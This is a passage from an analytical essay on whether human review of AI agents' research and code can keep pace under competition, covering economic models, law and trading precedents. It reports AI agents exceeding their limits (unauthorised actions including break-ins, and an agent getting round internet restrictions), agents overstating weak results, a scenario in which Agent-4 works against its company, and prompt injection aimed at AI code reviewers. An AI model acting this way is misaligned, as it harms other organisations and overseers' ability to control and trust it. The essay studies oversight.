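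The authors rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software and a deadline extension. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, objected that an agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few that failed.

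Requiring human approval of the agents' plans would probably not have prevented this. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so they might well have approved both plans. The trouble started soon afterwards, when one agent settled on a method after five hours of exploration, although it had planned about 42. An expert who checked its work at the end of the first day could have sent it back with most of its time and money unspent.

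Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviewer identified many of the faults that the experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A company might use such a reviewer to reject weak papers before a person reads them. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that they can't tell how accurate it is, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

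The study covers only two papers because grading took days and required people who knew the exact question. Suppose an expert needs two working days per paper and does nothing else. She can grade 2.5 papers a week, while an agent that works around the clock and takes six days per paper produces about 1.2, so she can keep up with two agents. Each paper in the study cost less than $1,500 in model use, so a company could easily afford to produce more papers than she could grade.

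Better agents might make the reviewer's job slower. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and had faults that an expert could easily see. A paper that is nearly right takes longer to judge, because the reviewer has to search for a subtle mistake that may not exist.

The study is small. Its authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits what the model will do in frontier AI research, but they saw many of the same failures when they gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

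### A year of research every week

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines what happens when agents no longer have these weaknesses. In September 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. In a day they do

300,000 × 50 × 24 = 360 million hours of work at human speed

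Assuming the company had 1,000 staff who each spent eight hours a day on review, it would have 8,000 hours of human review a day, and each of those hours would have to cover 45,000 hours of work. A six-minute review would cover 4,500 hours, more than two years of one person's full-time work. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 counts running time without adjusting for speed. The scenario's ratio would be 900 to one if measured the same way.

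Agents would lose a lot of work time waiting for human review. If a request arrives at six in the evening and the reviewer answers at ten the next morning, the agent loses 16 hours, in which it could have done work that would take a person 800 hours. A project that would take one person 2,000 hours takes Agent-4 only 40. If each of the five decisions waited overnight, the project would take 120 hours, two thirds of them spent waiting. Staff could avoid the overnight delay by working in shifts, as OpenBrain's researchers do in the scenario, but shifts don't add hours of expert attention.

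The 45,000-to-one ratio overstates how many results people would have to judge. In the scenario, this labour speeds up progress in algorithms only about 50-fold, because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Its staff would therefore face about a year's worth of progress each week, which is still too much for anyone to follow closely.

Progress has been slower than the scenario assumed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the same group as the scenario, estimates very roughly that quantitative measures advanced at 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the 29 months from the scenario's publication to September 2027 would become about 45, which points to the end of 2028. This extrapolation is crude because the grading covers only 2025 and the scenario expects progress to accelerate as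 AI takes over more of the research.

People in the scenario give up the five decisions gradually. In mid-2027 the best researchers still contribute some taste and planning, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it weeks ago. By the autumn, there are signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the main decision left to people is whether to keep using it. A committee of company and government representatives must decide, relying heavily on an older AI's monitoring. The committee keeps the most important approval, but its members have little independent knowledge of the research behind it.

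Other projections also have people directing or verifying AI work. Anthropic's June 2026 report describes three possible futures. In one, AI does most of the development work while people set its direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the report's estimate that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000, which means each person would direct the work of a thousand. In the most extreme future, AI systems design their own successors. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects people to move into oversight and verification in that case, and the pace to depend almost entirely on available computing power. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could choose its own research questions with less human input.

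### When chips run out before reviewers

Review may matter less to the speed of AI research if computing power runs out first. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out the sceptics' argument that testing ideas eventually requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, so adding AI researchers achieves little without more chips. Experiments already use most of companies' computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments and other training that never reached a product.

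A simple model shows how the two limits interact. If people must judge every result before it counts, then

completed experiments per day = the smaller of (chip-hours / chip-hours per experiment) and (review hours / review hours per result)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chip-hours a day and each experiment uses 500, so it can run 200 experiments a day. Its 50 reviewers each have six hours a day, or 300 hours in total. The table shows how many experiments the company completes a day if each result takes one hour or three hours to judge.

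| | One hour per result | Three hours per result |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 100 |
| Twice the chips | 300 | 100 |
| Twice the reviewers | 200 | 200 |
| Twice both | 400 | 200 |

If each review takes one hour, chips are the limit and extra reviewers add nothing, while at three hours reviewers are the limit and extra chips add nothing. In practice, reviewers and chips can partly replace each other, since a careful researcher may get the same answer from a smaller experiment. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how much labour and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

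A shortage of chips also makes review easier, because it limits the number of results to check and makes each experiment valuable enough to justify spending a day on its design.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI's help with research is strong enough to keep speeding up AI progress without more people or chips. Their condition is

return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

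They estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude after a rise of 16 points, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also expect the gain per point to be growing. A shortage of either chips or human judgement would lower the middle term, so it isn't possible to tell from the 9% which of them is holding research back.

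One proposal is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. New researchers bring ideas as well as time for review, so the survey should also cover how progress would change if someone competent read every result from existing work the day it came in. A randomised experiment would be more convincing than managers' guesses, but much more expensive.

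In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that they were limited more by a lack of chips than by a lack of ideas. This doesn't show that anyone had time to study the additional results.

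Prices are weaker evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that computing power may be getting more expensive, as one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing. Growing customer demand could also raise prices. Agents also compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

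The most direct evidence would be a log of where each project spends its time. Long waits before experiments start would suggest that chips are the bottleneck, while finished results that nobody has opened would suggest that review is. Short waits for review could mean that reviewers are approving results unread, so the company would also need to plant faulty results and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's finding that interactive sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people covers only one of these delays. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures of whether oversight keeps up. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

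Different kinds of research will probably hit different limits. A new design for a large model needs expensive training runs, so chips are likely to run short first. An agent needs few chips to write a theoretical argument or analyse old results, so expert review time is more likely to be the limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making a finished model run more efficiently. If so, research that only an expert can judge would advance more slowly than the rest, even with plenty of agents and chips.

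## Whether competition will thin or remove review

A developer whose research is waiting for expert reviewers has a quicker remedy than hiring more of them, which is to review less. The argument that competition will push developers to do this has five steps:

1. Human review slows down any developer who keeps it.
2. A rival can leave it out.
3. The rival works faster at once and keeps the profit.
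4. The errors that review would have caught do their damage later, and part of the damage falls on customers or strangers.
5. Developers who review less pull ahead, and the others copy them or lose business.

Any step in this argument can fail. A law may stop rivals from skipping review, customers may pay more for checked work, and harm may come quickly and fall on the developer who caused it. The pressure to cut review is therefore stronger in some kinds of work than in others.

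### The demand that safe AI keep up

Alignment researchers met the same problem before coding agents existed. The EA Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with leaving it unaligned. If that cost is high, people who care less about alignment will build unaligned systems and may outcompete developers who align theirs. For this reason, Paul Christiano has long asked for aligned AI that stays competitive with unaligned AI. He distinguishes finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, from reducing it through better techniques.

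An approval gate adds to this tax even if the agent is perfectly aligned, because the agent still has to wait. Christiano has also described a disadvantage unrelated to waiting. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no person can follow. The overseer can approve the design without understanding it, or reject it and give up all such designs. A rival who approves them can still use them. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait but wouldn't give the overseer back the rejected designs.

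### Two developers with the same agents

The ten-hour job used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law shows how large the pressure to cut review can be. With an agent 50 times faster, the agent's part takes 0.18 hours and the review still takes one hour. Developer A reviews every job and needs 1.18 hours for each, while Developer B reviews nothing and needs 0.18 hours. Each job builds on the previous one, so neither developer can run jobs in parallel. In 118 hours, A finishes 100 jobs and B finishes about 656.

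Suppose each job earns $1,000, one job in a hundred contains a serious error, and review catches 80% of these errors. Then

profit = jobs × $1,000 − undetected errors × cost of each error

Third, A could adopt triage. A scorer picks out the riskiest tenth of the jobs, which contain 80% of the errors, and A reviews only those. The average job then takes 0.28 hours, A finishes about 421 jobs, and review catches 64% of the errors.

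| Cost of one undetected error | Profit if A reviews everything | Profit if A reviews the riskiest tenth | Profit for B, who reviews nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $98,000 | $406,000 | $590,000 |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | $270,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $118,000 | −$656,000 |
| $300,000 | $40,000 | −$34,000 | −$1,311,000 |

Dropping review is most profitable when an undetected error costs less than about $46,000. Triage is most profitable between that figure and about $244,000, and full review is most profitable above that range. With these numbers, competition would thin review across a wide range of work and remove it only where errors cost little.

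The most profitable policy can change if the developer doesn't pay for all of the damage. In the last row, where each error costs $300,000, full review is the only profitable policy when the developer pays for everything. If the developer pays only a tenth of the damage, full review becomes the least profitable of the three. B then makes about $459,000, more than A can make either way, while other people lose $1.77 million.

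B's choice looks even better at first because serious errors can take time to appear. B finishes its first hundred jobs in 18 hours and has a 37% chance of making no serious errors in them. If serious errors occur only once in 10,000 jobs, that chance is 99%. A manager at A who watches B for a month may reasonably conclude that review was a waste of time.

The pressure is much weaker when jobs don't depend on one another, because A can run many agents side by side and hire people to review their work. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, an hour of review pays for itself once an undetected error costs more than $12,500. When jobs have to run one at a time, reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing only if an error costs more than about $87,000. Competition should therefore threaten review most when each result has to wait for the one before it, or when suitable reviewers can't be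 hired at any reasonable wage, and both may be true of AI research.

### An economic model of unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Their model compares two costs for each task. In its simplest form,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power and reusable knowledge

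cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

A company uses an agent if automating the task costs less than a human wage. It pays an expert to verify the result if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on the check. The two decisions sort tasks into four groups.

| | The company can afford to verify | The company can't afford to verify |
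|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper | Agents do the work and people check it | Agents do the work and nobody checks it |
| A person is cheaper | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work on their own judgement |

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate every task, which moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. The cost to verify would halve only if errors showed up in half the time or experts had twice the experience at the same wage. But experienced people usually charge more, and an expert with twice the experience at three times the wage raises the cost of a check by 50%. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the top-right group to grow.

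The paper measures the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can understate the danger. If agents can do six out of ten tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify six, but only four tasks are on both lists, the gap is zero, yet agents do two tasks that nobody checks. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the unchecked tasks are what matter.

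Companies in the model use unverified work because they collect all the savings and bear only part of the harm, as developer B did when it paid for a tenth of it. Verification also benefits rivals, because they can use the tools and knowledge that a company produces when it studies its agents' failures. Each company therefore has a reason to leave that work to others. The effort companies put into verification falls towards zero as their share of the harm does.

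The formula for the cost to verify probably overstates the cost of finding errors that an expert can spot quickly but that would otherwise surface slowly. It multiplies the expert's wage by the time until errors show, on the grounds that she remains responsible for the result until then. This may suit a venture capitalist, whose mistakes take years to appear. But an engineer might need twelve minutes to spot a mistake in export tax that the accountants would discover three months later. Under the formula, her check would be very expensive unless her experience counted for a great deal.

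Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model to data, and they chose the values in their charts to illustrate it. The widening gap follows largely from their assumption that computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't. They only sketch the part about competition and leave its full treatment to a later version. So the model explains how unchecked work could spread, but it can't be used to predict how fast or how far.

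Its forecast is also more moderate than its warnings about a "Hollow Economy" suggest. It predicts that companies will keep paying experts where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and will turn to sampling and automated tests as agents multiply. The paper recommends that companies limit their agents accordingly:

most agents allowed = tolerated amount of bad work / (misaligned share × unverified share)

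A limit on how much bad work a company may produce would give a company that wants to grow a reason to verify more. Suppose the limit equals the output of 30 agents, 30% of the company's work is unverified, and 10% of that unverified work goes against what people intended. The company may then run 30 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 1,000 agents. If it cuts the unverified share to 15%, it may run 2,000. The market doesn't impose such a limit, so a regulator or an insurer would have to.

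### The case against mandatory code review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies can't keep requiring people to review what agents write. He says the queue grows as agents speed up. Review then slows the company down without protecting it, because reviewers approve changes when the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort.

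He also argues that mandatory review of routine changes, such as small features, bug fixes and updates to other people's software, is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and he expects agents to miss steadily fewer of the faults that a person would catch.

Monperrus doesn't put a number on the benefit. Suppose a review takes twelve minutes and costs $20, one routine change in 500 has a fault that AI reviewers missed, and a person would catch half of these faults. Review then pays only if such a fault costs more than 20 / (0.002 × 0.5) = $20,000 on average. He is surely right about the wording of a help page, but he may well be wrong about a small change to the tax code. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as routine before anyone knows which contain the faults.

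His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He offers no new experiment, and his source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code is a 2015 paper on Microsoft, which predates coding agents. A longer version of *The End of Code Review* leaves the question of how agents compare with human reviewers to future research, and says that without a proper benchmark, claims either way "rest on proxy evidence". A blog post about the paper, *The End of Code Review?*, reports one such benchmark, c-CRAB from the National University of Singapore, on which AI reviewers together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. That result doesn't show that people review better, because a human reviewer with forty pull requests waiting might do no better.

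The longer version also answers several objections. One is that an AI reviewer may silently approve a faulty change. Monperrus replies that a company can require several different models to agree, which helps only as far as their errors differ. Another is that AI reviewers share blind spots with the agents that wrote the code, and so miss the same security flaws. He replies that a company can have models specialised in security approve the code's security, but this does not address other kinds of shared blind spots. A third is that nobody would be accountable. He replies that automated tests already block releases without a named person behind each verdict. But a test applies a rule that somebody wrote and can explain, and it leaves the decision to release with a person, whereas an AI reviewer that approves a change makes that decision itself. He also concedes that an outsider could hide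 instructions to the AI reviewer in a code comment, and says nobody has a complete defence. For public projects, which accept code from strangers, this may be the best practical reason to keep a human reviewer.

The most persuasive reply to him, the blog post *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, agrees with him that a group of agents can now take over the line-by-line search for defects. It denies that this ends review, because people still have to decide whether a change should exist and understand the system well enough to answer for it. They needn't do this one pull request at a time. A developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks proposes that teams periodically read parts of the agent-written code together, "not to find bugs" but to make sure everyone understands how the system now works.

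Monperrus would still keep people involved. In the longer version, they would read a structured summary of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents are unsure or a change exceeds a set risk threshold. But approving summaries could become as much of a habit as approving code.

### What the companies did in 2026

Some company decisions fit the forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition is close to a direct statement of the competition argument, from a company that had promised to resist it. Because the pledge covered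 whole models and not the approval of individual requests, its withdrawal is evidence about safeguards in general.

Product decisions also point towards less human review. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, GitHub allowed Copilot's approval to count towards a merge, and the company studied by He and colleagues let the share of pull requests with human review fall by about 21 percentage points. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher doesn't specify how much its human supervisors would read.

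AI companies have also paused some work, which goes against the forecast. During 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including break-ins at other organisations. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

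OpenAI went further in September. After another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for public release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

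These pauses show that competition doesn't always keep companies from slowing down, even those with the most to lose. They are also what we would expect from the two-developer example once errors seriously harm the developer. The incidents were public, other organisations could name the company responsible, and politicians took an interest. A fault that spreads quietly through customers' software would put much less pressure on the developer responsible.

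A pause also differs from a permanent increase in review. Most of these pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI made the end of its September pause depend on additional safeguards, which could be automated. The pauses probably also set companies back less than it appears. When OpenAI restricted work on one model in August, other projects used most of the freed chips. Better evidence against the forecast would be a company that kept slower, fuller review for a year while its rivals did not.

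Some executives have asked for a way to share the burden. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

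At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Such an agreement helps most when each company can verify that the others are keeping to it. Outside evaluators might be able to verify a pause in training, because training involves thousands of chips. It would be harder to verify that a rival's engineers were reading the code their agents write.

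Catalini and colleagues argue that the incentives of companies and nations make any attempt to slow automation futile. They model the rivalry between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. "Futile" is too strong, since two leading developers have stopped some of their most valuable work. But those pauses were short and each company was responding to its own incidents, so they don't refute the argument about incentives.

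### What the law requires

A law can weaken the second step of the argument by forbidding rivals to skip review. The EU AI Act comes closest to doing this. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

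These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. A coding agent at an online shop normally isn't one. For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that people can step in, not that they approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

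The duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Competition can therefore shape companies' habits for up to 16 more months before the duties apply.

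Liability addresses the fourth step by making the developer pay for more of the damage. In the example with $300,000 errors, raising the developer's share from a tenth to the whole changed full review from the worst policy to the best, without a regulator requiring any review. Catalini and colleagues favour this approach, with compulsory insurance or financial guarantees that grow with the number of agents and the harm they could do. They add that insurers can't price the risk until companies report incidents in a standard form and keep records that outsiders can audit. They also warn that private insurers may not be able to cover the largest risks.

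The EU has taken a step in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which member states must apply from December 2026. The directive makes producers of defective software liable without proof of negligence. It covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. If a shop charged a customer tax twice, for example, she would have to rely on other law.

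### How trading replaced the human check

Stock trading went through a similar change fifteen years ago. Brokers are responsible for the orders their customers send to an exchange, and a person could once look at an order before it went out. Then computers began to send thousands of orders a second. Some brokers let fast-trading customers connect to exchanges without going through the brokers' checks, because even a tiny delay could make a customer miss a trade. Brokers that insisted on checks risked losing those customers to competitors that skipped them.

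In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with its market access rule. Every broker with access to an exchange must have automated controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a set credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. People now set the limits and check that they work, while software applies them to each order without human approval. Because every broker with access must have these controls, no broker gains an advantage by skipping them.

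The rule did not prevent heavy losses at Knight Capital, a large trading firm that became the first company the SEC penalised under it. On 1 August 2012, Knight was using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers, and nobody had checked his work. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the firm's limits were not connected to the part of the system that failed.

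Copying software to a server is among the most routine changes, and a colleague could have checked it in minutes, so the case is a reason not to drop human review from every routine change. It is at least as strong a reason to have automated limits, because a working cap would have stopped the millions of orders that nobody could have read as they went out.

The comparison with AI agents also has limits. A broker can recognize a dangerous order by a number, such as a price far from the market or a position larger than the firm's capital. Companies can set similar caps on how much an agent may spend, delete or send, but no such number separates a good research conclusion from a bad one. Knight also found out within the hour and bore the loss itself. A company whose agents spread a subtle fault through other people's software is unlikely to do either.

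### Dropped, nominal or moved

"Less review" can mean three different things, and the competition argument doesn't distinguish between them.

| | What happens to a request | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Review dropped | It takes effect, and no person checks it or the system that let it through | No human approval |
| Review made nominal | A person approves it without the time or information to judge it | Full human approval |
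| Review moved to rules and samples | Software applies limits that people set, and people read the exceptions and a sample of the rest | Approval of few requests, with regular checks of the rules |

Developers are most likely to drop review where an error does them little harm, either because the mistake is small or because somebody else bears the consequences. StrongDM's instruction that nobody review its code could belong in the first row or the third, depending on how much effort its engineers put into the tests that replaced review.

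Nominal review is most likely where a law, a customer or a company policy requires a signature but nobody limits how many requests arrive. The thousand-agent company whose reviewers had nine seconds per request was in this position. A stricter law could make nominal review more common. If the EU required a person to approve every output of every agent, companies would have a strong reason to collect approvals as cheaply as possible. The records would then look better than under the trading rule, even though the protection would be worse.

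The third outcome takes the most work, because people have to write the limits, maintain them and act on what they find in the samples. It is most likely where the developer bears the consequences of its errors and can state in advance what a dangerous action looks like. Anthropic's monitoring of its own research agents is an example. Software screens every action, and people read about fifty cases a week. If people stop reading the sample, or never change a limit because of what they find, they have dropped review even though the software is still running.
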